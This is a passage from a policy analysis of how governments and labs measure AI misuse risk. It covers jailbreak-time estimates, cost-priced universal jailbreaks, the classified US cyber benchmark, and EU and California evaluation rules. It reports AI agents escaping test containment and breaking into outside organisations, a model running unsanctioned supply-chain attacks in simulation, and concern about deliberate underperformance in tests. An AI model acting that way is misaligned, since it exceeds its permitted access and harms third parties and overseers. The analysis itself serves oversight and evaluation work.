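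The developer then estimates how long novices would need to cause the harm with the protected model, and how many would persist for that long. It makes the same estimates for a world without the model. The difference between the two cases is the risk the model adds.

Clymer and colleagues set three rules for using this estimate. The developer doesn't release the model if the added risk exceeds a threshold. After release, it keeps testing with new jailbreaks that appear on social media and black markets. If the estimate is rising towards the threshold, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate reaches it. Clymer and colleagues assume that a repair takes up to a month, so the developer has to act on its forecast for a month ahead. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, and a real developer would have to show how fast it can respond.

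### Two models with the same success rate

Two models with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how long their safeguards hold against experts. In an invented example, models X and Y each give harmful answers to 50 of 500 benchmark prompts. Model X has a general flaw that most of the prompts happen not to trigger, while Model Y's 50 failures are unrelated errors. Experts who can adapt their attacks find a universal jailbreak for X in 15 minutes but need a hundred times as long to find one for Y.

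| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 500 fixed prompts | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Novice time, if novices take ten times as long | 2.5 hours | 250 hours |
| Novices out of 1,000 who would persist that long | 700 | 20 |
| Extra attacks that succeed, if the model's help raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points | 35 | 1 |

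The benchmark ranks the models equally, but X leads to 35 times as many successful attacks as Y. The ratio isn't 100, the ratio of 250 hours to 2.5, because it depends on how many people give up between those two times. Nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists would keep trying, so a developer would have to fill in that row of the table using expert judgement. If 300 of the novices were willing to spend 250 hours, Y would lead to 15 extra attacks and its advantage would be much smaller.

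The extra protection also matters less against professionals, since a criminal gang that can pay an expert for a week can break either model.

If somebody posts a working jailbreak for Model Y online, novices can copy it in minutes, because the measured 25 hours applied only to the first person to find it. At least 700 novices then get past Y's safeguards, and Y becomes at least as dangerous as X until its developer fixes the flaw.

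### How far to trust the hours

This problem affects the institute's own figures. The ten-minute jailbreak was that quick because someone else had already found and published the flaw. If the newer model's jailbreak had become public, the next attacker would also have needed less than the original seven hours. A developer can patch the flaw, but only in copies of the model that it hosts.

Automation may also make expert hours a poor guide to what an attack costs. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool pays for computing and model queries instead of a specialist's time. Developers have also strengthened their safeguards since 2025, so the times in the December report could now be too long or too short.

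Another weakness is the small number of trials. The report gives only one time for each model in the 40-fold comparison. If each time comes from a single search, and a tester who hasn't succeeded yet is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, then times of 10 minutes and 7 hours are compatible with a true ratio of anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600, at 95% confidence. With five independent testers per model and the same average times, the range would narrow to 11 to 156. The improvement is probably real, since a known flaw was enough for one model and not for the other, but "40 times" is much more precise than the evidence justifies.

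A different expert might have needed two hours or twenty. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff, but doesn't say in the report how much longer. In the invented example, lowering the assumed factor from ten to three would cut the novice's time with Model Y from 250 hours to 75, and many more people might persist for that long.

Testers also respond to incentives. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic paid its red-teamers once they extracted half as much detail as an unprotected model would give, so they had less reason to look for a more powerful attack. The successful red-teamers seem to have exploited weaknesses in Anthropic's grading more than in its safeguards. Evaluators who use different success thresholds or rewards will therefore report different times for the same model.

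Finally, the AI Security Institute warns that its compliance rates don't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find one.

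| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

This approach solves several of the problems with expert hours. The same software attacks every model, so the results don't depend on how well a particular tester performed. FAR.AI also names the models. A purchasing officer could use the table to rule out Grok 4.5 for sensitive work, at least until xAI improves its safeguards. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard, based on defences that some developers already use, which governments could require when they buy AI.

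But the prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and has FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI held some attacks back and calls its results a floor, so the institute's experts might still be able to jailbreak the two models that withstood its toolkit. Some amateurs could afford even $14,000. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

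As with the combined FORTRESS score, models with weaker safeguards matter too, because an attacker who finds Claude Fable 5's safeguards take too long to break can switch to Grok 4.5 if it is capable enough for the task.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report in a standard way how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. It also recommends separate results for each major way of accessing a model. The institute's times would be more useful to buyers if they came with this information.

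### Who gets the results

Before the Trends Report, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers can use the details to fix flaws, sometimes before release. The institute gives ministers and officials evidence about national security risks and also shares findings with allied governments. It publishes trends for the public without naming models or companies.

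The institute does name models in other work. In September 2026, for example, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests before the model's release. Those tests examined what the model did of its own accord, with its cyber filters switched off, so they don't show how well its safeguards resist misuse. There are reasonable arguments for leaving out names when publishing jailbreak times. Naming a model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes would show criminals which one to use, and companies might be less willing to cooperate if testing led to bad publicity. But without names, a hospital or a foreign government can't find out whether it is using the model that took ten minutes to jailbreak or the one that took seven hours.

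The institute depends on cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI because their work with it is voluntary. In September 2026, the White House asked both companies to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). By 11 October, the administration had reversed its position and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Because the measure takes days of expert work, such delays may mean that the results arrive after the model's public release.

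The Trends Report doesn't identify any release, restriction or law that changed because of a measured time. The AI Security Institute says that finding and fixing vulnerabilities with developers is a key part of its work, but it doesn't link the published times to particular fixes. It planned to publish regular editions of the report, which would show whether the times are still rising, but had not released a second by late October 2026.

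## The classified US benchmark for cyber capability

The US government has not published the method or results of its main test of models' cyber capability. President Trump ordered the test on 2 June 2026 in a public executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. By comparison, the UK institute publishes jailbreak times but does not name the models.

The order changed course for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. An analysis on Mondaq attributes the change to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as the open-weight GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

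In late May, the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order sets out how the government will test models and get early access to them.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.
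2. They set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. Within the same 60 days, the agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model still under development is covered.
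4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no date for public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a covered model on 31 March, the government's access could start on 1 March. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order has two notable differences from the May draft, both in this part, and one is a change to the period of government access.

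The order is ambiguous about what the NSA's director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of each model or both. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, read it as the power to decide when to share assessments. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

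Section 3 states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. But this clause limits only section 3, not the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bipartisan group of House members then asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes a government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well.

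A developer that has seen this happen may think it wise to volunteer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggests that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark measures capability, and the order doesn't mention any test of safeguards. Two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one refused nearly every malicious request and the other refused none. The designation would therefore have been little help with the decision on Fable 5, which the government restricted because of a jailbreak. The test also covers only cyber capability, so being able to help someone make a pathogen wouldn't make a model "covered".

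A capability test suits the order's defensive aims better. CISA must make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. A model with a high score is therefore one that defenders should have early, as well as one that attackers would want. The case for early access depends on how many flaws the partners can fix before attackers get a comparable model.

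### The withheld framework

On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went over it with invited companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House didn't plan to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to ask how the administration assesses models and limits access to them (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity*, 2026).

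Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it objected to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government quickly produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

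The non-profit then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld records.

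| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

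The index seems to reveal more than the 132 pages did. The messages cleared partners for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was already approving partners while it was still writing the rules. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The number of messages doesn't show how many partners or models there were.

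The government cites only one record on the programme's legal authority, the draft order, and lists none on the terms for joining the clearinghouse. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the non-profit's account of its case, claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The messages to AI companies support the claim about customers, at least for early access. The claim about companies goes beyond the order, which lets developers release models without asking permission, although the June export controls show that the government can interrupt a release by other means.

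### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's public reports on its model reviews could have partly substituted for the classified results. But on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause those reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, says the instruction applied to reports on the capabilities of leading models.

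CAISI nevertheless published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September. Most likely, the halt applied only to American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. All three models are Chinese, and Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. American models appear only as comparisons, and CAISI calls those in its GLM-5.2 report "historical". Officials may also have paused all publication and then allowed it again a few weeks later. Budd had asked them on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and the GLM-5.2 report came out the following month. Nobody has published the instruction itself, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

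CAISI has also continued to publish guidance on methods. NIST lists a document on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But CAISI has not published an assessment of any new American frontier model. Its earlier comparisons were of Chinese models, so the halt mainly prevented reports that might have followed.

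CAISI's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda, although the AI Action Plan also asks for them. The change seems to predate the June instruction, since CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

### CAISI and the White House

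CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a web page about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director has since led CAISI temporarily.

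In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

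Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money, which is somewhat persuasive because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. None of these accounts identifies an altered test result. The evidence shows that the White House has intervened in CAISI's leadership and could influence what CAISI tests and publishes.

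### Reasons for secrecy

If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, either to get a high score and impress customers or to fail the tasks and avoid a government review. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of cheating harder.

Publishing the benchmark could also help attackers. A realistic cyber test may contain working attacks, and if its tasks used unfixed software flaws, anyone who read them could exploit those flaws. Criminals could use scores for named models to decide which ones are most worth jailbreaking or stealing. The NSA may also be able to compare a model's abilities with classified information about what foreign hackers can already do. That would bring the test closer to measuring marginal risk, which public benchmarks rarely measure.

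The programme also relies on developers voluntarily handing over unreleased models and lists of customers, which they might stop doing if the government published what it learned. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, acknowledges the NSA's expertise and warns that adversaries could steal American technology.

These arguments are strongest for the tasks and much weaker for the seven-page framework. The government claims that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but White House staff have already taken companies through the framework. If the framework contains the threshold or technical details of the test, officials could remove those passages and publish the rest. The government says that no part of any record can be separated and released, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the records.

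### Costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't correct errors in a classified test. Two public reports in July gave different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, so readers could notice the difference and treat small gaps between scores with caution. On a classified test, a similar difference could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside the government knowing.

Many of the people who need the results won't get them. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, but doesn't mention states, allies or buyers. A rural hospital might get access to a covered model without learning how it scored, and a utility that hears about a dangerous new model won't know which attacks have become easier. Allied governments can run their own tests only if they get access to the models, and the White House tried to delay Britain's access in September.

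Secrecy also favours companies that have already seen the rules. Stan reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose code isn't public. If so, it may exclude open-weight models. Senate Democrats warn that an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models (*Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, Washington Examiner).

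Because the benchmark is classified, a developer that is out of favour with the administration can't prove that officials judged its model by a stricter standard. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, given the removal of Burns and the June export controls. The government also can't show that it applied the same threshold to everyone, even when it did.

### Publishing part of the programme

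The government can publish some parts of the classified programme and withhold others. The risks and benefits of publication differ for each part. Scale AI, MLCommons and CAISI all publish results from tests that are partly or wholly private.

| Part of the programme | Main risk of publishing it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers train on them and attackers copy them | Researchers checking the test |
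| Number and type of tasks, attempts allowed, scoring | Small if the description is general | Researchers, and allies building comparable tests |
| Threshold | Developers aim just below it | Developers planning releases, Congress |
| Covered models and their scores | Attackers learn which models to target | Utilities, states, allies, buyers |
| Rules of the framework | Small once technical details are removed | Smaller developers, courts |
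| Trusted partners | Hackers learn who has early access | Congress, competitors |

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules, the general method and the scores with their margins of error, while keeping the tasks and the partners' names secret. Suppose the test has 100 private tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. If a model solves 55, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its true success rate could be above or below the threshold. Readers could see from these numbers alone that the decision was close and ask for a larger test, which they couldn't do if they were told only that the model was covered.

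Officials could delay publishing the scores until a model is on sale and software companies have fixed the flaws used in the test. Attackers would then learn less from the scores, and public benchmarks would often have already shown which models are strongest. Utilities need warnings sooner, so the government could tell them privately which kinds of attack have become easier. Officials could also publish broad capability bands and keep the exact cutoff secret if they worried that developers would aim just below it.

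Outsiders would still have to trust that the secret tasks are realistic and that officials reported the scores honestly. Reviewers with security clearances could examine both, for instance at the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes. An allied institute could run the same tasks on the same model and publish whether it got a similar score. Either check would require the NSA to share the tasks with people it doesn't control, which would increase the risk of a leak.

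## How the EU's AI rules use model evaluations

The European Union's rules for testing advanced models are public, unlike the US framework, but developers choose most of the tests and thresholds themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks, such as those to public health or security, that come with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the duties can apply before anyone has tested what the model can do.

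These developers must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, according to the Act's text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They must also document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score.

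The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Code is voluntary. Signing it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but doesn't prove it, and developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

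### From a list of risks to a decision

Every signatory must assess four risks. Three are mainly about misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control over a model. For weapons and cyberattacks, the main questions are whether the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to get started and whether it significantly increases the damage they could do.

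Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four listed, but they may decide that fraud and small-scale extortion, which are not listed, don't qualify. FORTRESS has roughly the opposite gap, since it covers fraud but not offensive cyber operations.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, collects outside information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, which would come close to the expected harm that officials want to know, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate".

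The developer then defines tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer compares the model with the tiers and adds a safety margin. Suppose a cyber tier starts at 60% of a set of hacking tasks and a model solves 48%. The sampling error is up to 7 points, and the developer's earlier models gained about 10 points after release, when users gave them better tools. Adding both to the score gives 65%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. With a margin of only 5 points, the model would stay below the tier. Samwald and colleagues require an "appropriate"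 margin without setting its size.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

### Which tests count and how good they must be

Samwald and colleagues' examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of human uplift. Developers can choose among them, but must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. One developer could therefore base its biological assessment mostly on a question set while another runs a laboratory trial.

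The Code is stricter about quality.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Accurate results within the test, for example from large enough samples and questions kept out of the training data |
| External validity | Results that are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results when others repeat the test with the same data, code and conditions |
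| Elicitation | Drawing out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and guarding against deliberate underperformance |
| Safeguard tests | Checking protections against jailbreaks and retraining, as far as the decision depends on them |
| Qualified staff | Knowledge of both testing and the risk in question |
| Enough time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
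| Independence | Tests by qualified outsiders as well as the developer's own team |

The last requirement has an exception for developers that search early and still can't find a qualified outside evaluator. They may proceed without one if they take the extra uncertainty into account. A public call open for 20 business days is enough of a search. Because few organisations can run realistic weapons tests, developers may need this exception often.

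### The report to the AI Office

The developer puts its results into a Model Report, where it must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what would make the explanation stop being true. The report also includes all relevant test results, the scoring methods, any comparison with human performance, and the risk with and without safeguards. The developer attaches any reports written by outside evaluators.

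For each relevant test, the AI Office also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to see what a test was like, but five are too few to estimate how often its judge was wrong. If a judge made mistakes on 20% of responses, five samples would contain no mistakes about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim version. The Code doesn't require the office's approval before release. Developers update the report when something seriously undermines its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

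The public gets less information than the AI Office, since developers publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may not see everything either, because developers can redact information when their own countries' national security laws require it. An American company, for example, might have to leave out what the NSA's classified test found.

### The "similarly safe or safer" comparison

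A developer can skip some of this work if its new model is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". For a given risk, the reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
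3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
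3. There is no known difference, for instance in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think it is materially higher.

A developer that meets all these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report, although it still has to give the AI Office a justification for the comparison.

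The comparison is valid only if the developer gives both models the same test in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 200 biology questions to compare a new model with one it released in May 2025. In 2025 it gave the old model five attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. In 2026 it gives the new model only one attempt at each.

| | Five attempts | One attempt |
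|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 62% (reported in 2025) | 40% |
| New model | 74% | 55% (reported in 2026) |

The reported scores make the new model look 7 points worse than the old one, but it scores 12 points higher when both get five attempts and 15 points higher when both get one. The experiment on five benchmarks suggests that changing the judge could cause a similar reversal. The developer therefore has to rerun the old model under the new conditions. The Code doesn't explicitly require this, but the comparison would hardly have internal validity without it.

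Identical conditions may still not be enough. If both models score 40% on the 200 questions and their errors are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.096

Even if the two models score equally, the new one could therefore be nearly 10 points more capable. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 questions, which is not a very light-weight test, though comparing the models question by question would reduce the number. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. On a cautious reading, the new model in this example would have to score about 10 points below the reference model.

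Biology questions also don't measure safeguards. A new model could have the same knowledge as the old one but a filter that is easier to bypass. It would meet the benchmark condition but should fail the third condition. To find the weakness, the developer may need to try the same attacks on both models.

The choice of reference model creates two more problems. A model from before July 2025 can qualify without ever having gone through the Code's assessment. A developer that relies on such a model should have to explain any poor public results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FORTRESS. The Code also doesn't clearly stop a model judged similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than the one before and the developer dismissed every increase as minor, the fifth would be 10 points above the original reference. Comparing every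 model with the original would prevent this.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can evaluate models. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, including more access than the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging during the tests, which would stop the developer from collecting the test questions. Outside experts can do the testing once the Commission has checked their ties to developers.

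The European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, according to its notice seeking contractors. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

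Fines and urgent bans both require evidence that the developer broke the rules, so a bad test result alone isn't enough for either. A very capable model may be legal if it has strong safeguards. A developer that skips the required tests could be fined even if its model is harmless. The EU's powers still go well beyond the voluntary US programme.

The European Commission needs its own tests, and has divided a tender worth €9.08 million into six lots to develop them. Five of the lots cover specific risks, including weapons and cyberattacks (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). According to a description of the tender, the contractors produce scenarios and thresholds, and build evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. The Commission will therefore be able to compare its own thresholds with the developers'.

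FAR.AI, which priced jailbreaks for its security leaderboard, leads the EU consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), is developing the biological tests and previously won a CAISI contract for such tests. If the EU and US use similar tests, they could compare results more easily, but any flaw in the tests would mislead both.

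The consulting company Capgemini leads a consortium on AI safety and cyber risk. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before highly capable models enter the EU market. The Commission has apparently not yet published results for any named model from these contracts.

The AI Office has modest resources. The whole tender is worth about as much as CAISI's budget for one year. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The EU also waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

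### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

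The Commission asked the companies to report all cases in which models had breached containment, and to say whether any affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

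Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies' test records are central evidence in these inquiries. The reported questions are about how the companies contained their models and assessed the risk, and there is no sign that the Commission is asking whether a model's score crossed a threshold. The incidents concern loss of control rather than misuse, but they still matter for misuse because a model that can break into real organisations by itself could also help a criminal do so. Under the Code, a serious incident is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

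The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers testing inside a company. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc relays, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the companies successfully argue that the Act doesn't cover internal testing, the AI Office may have to wait until a model is on the market before it can act on what happened in tests.

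### Flexible rules and incomparable reports

The Code's drafters had good reasons to leave the choice of tests to developers. Samwald and colleagues call finding the best methods "an evolving challenge" and require developers to keep up with the state of the art. A test written into law in 2025 might by now be so easy that the leading models all score about the same.

Developers wanted even more freedom. In comments on an earlier draft, industry representatives called many of the commitments overly prescriptive, warned that these would lock in fast-changing practices, and objected to having to prove their compliance proactively. In support of the Code, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that it gives developers a strong incentive to adopt "measurably safer practices".

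Companies may measure their models' risks in ways that can't be compared. One developer might set its biological risk tier at the average expert's score on a question set, and another at the point where a model doubles novices' success in a laboratory. If both report that their models are below the tier, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous. Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", but the Code doesn't provide them.

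The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. It will hold a workshop on them in January 2027 (European Commission, *Call for participants*). It is asking what access evaluators should have, who could grade them, and how long a company may delay publication of their findings. Embedded evaluators could catch a developer that chose an easy test, but their reports would be no easier to compare if each evaluator used different methods.

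The Commission could solve more of the problem by running its private tests on every leading model under the same conditions, alongside the tests that developers choose. It could replace its tests as models improve and publish the results without revealing the questions.

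## California's disclosure law and proposals for a common US hazard scale

California, like the EU, lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but it requires the largest developers to disclose their choices publicly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI. The act is milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

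### Whom SB 53 covers and what counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. A well-funded start-up with low revenue could therefore release a very capable model without publishing a safety framework.

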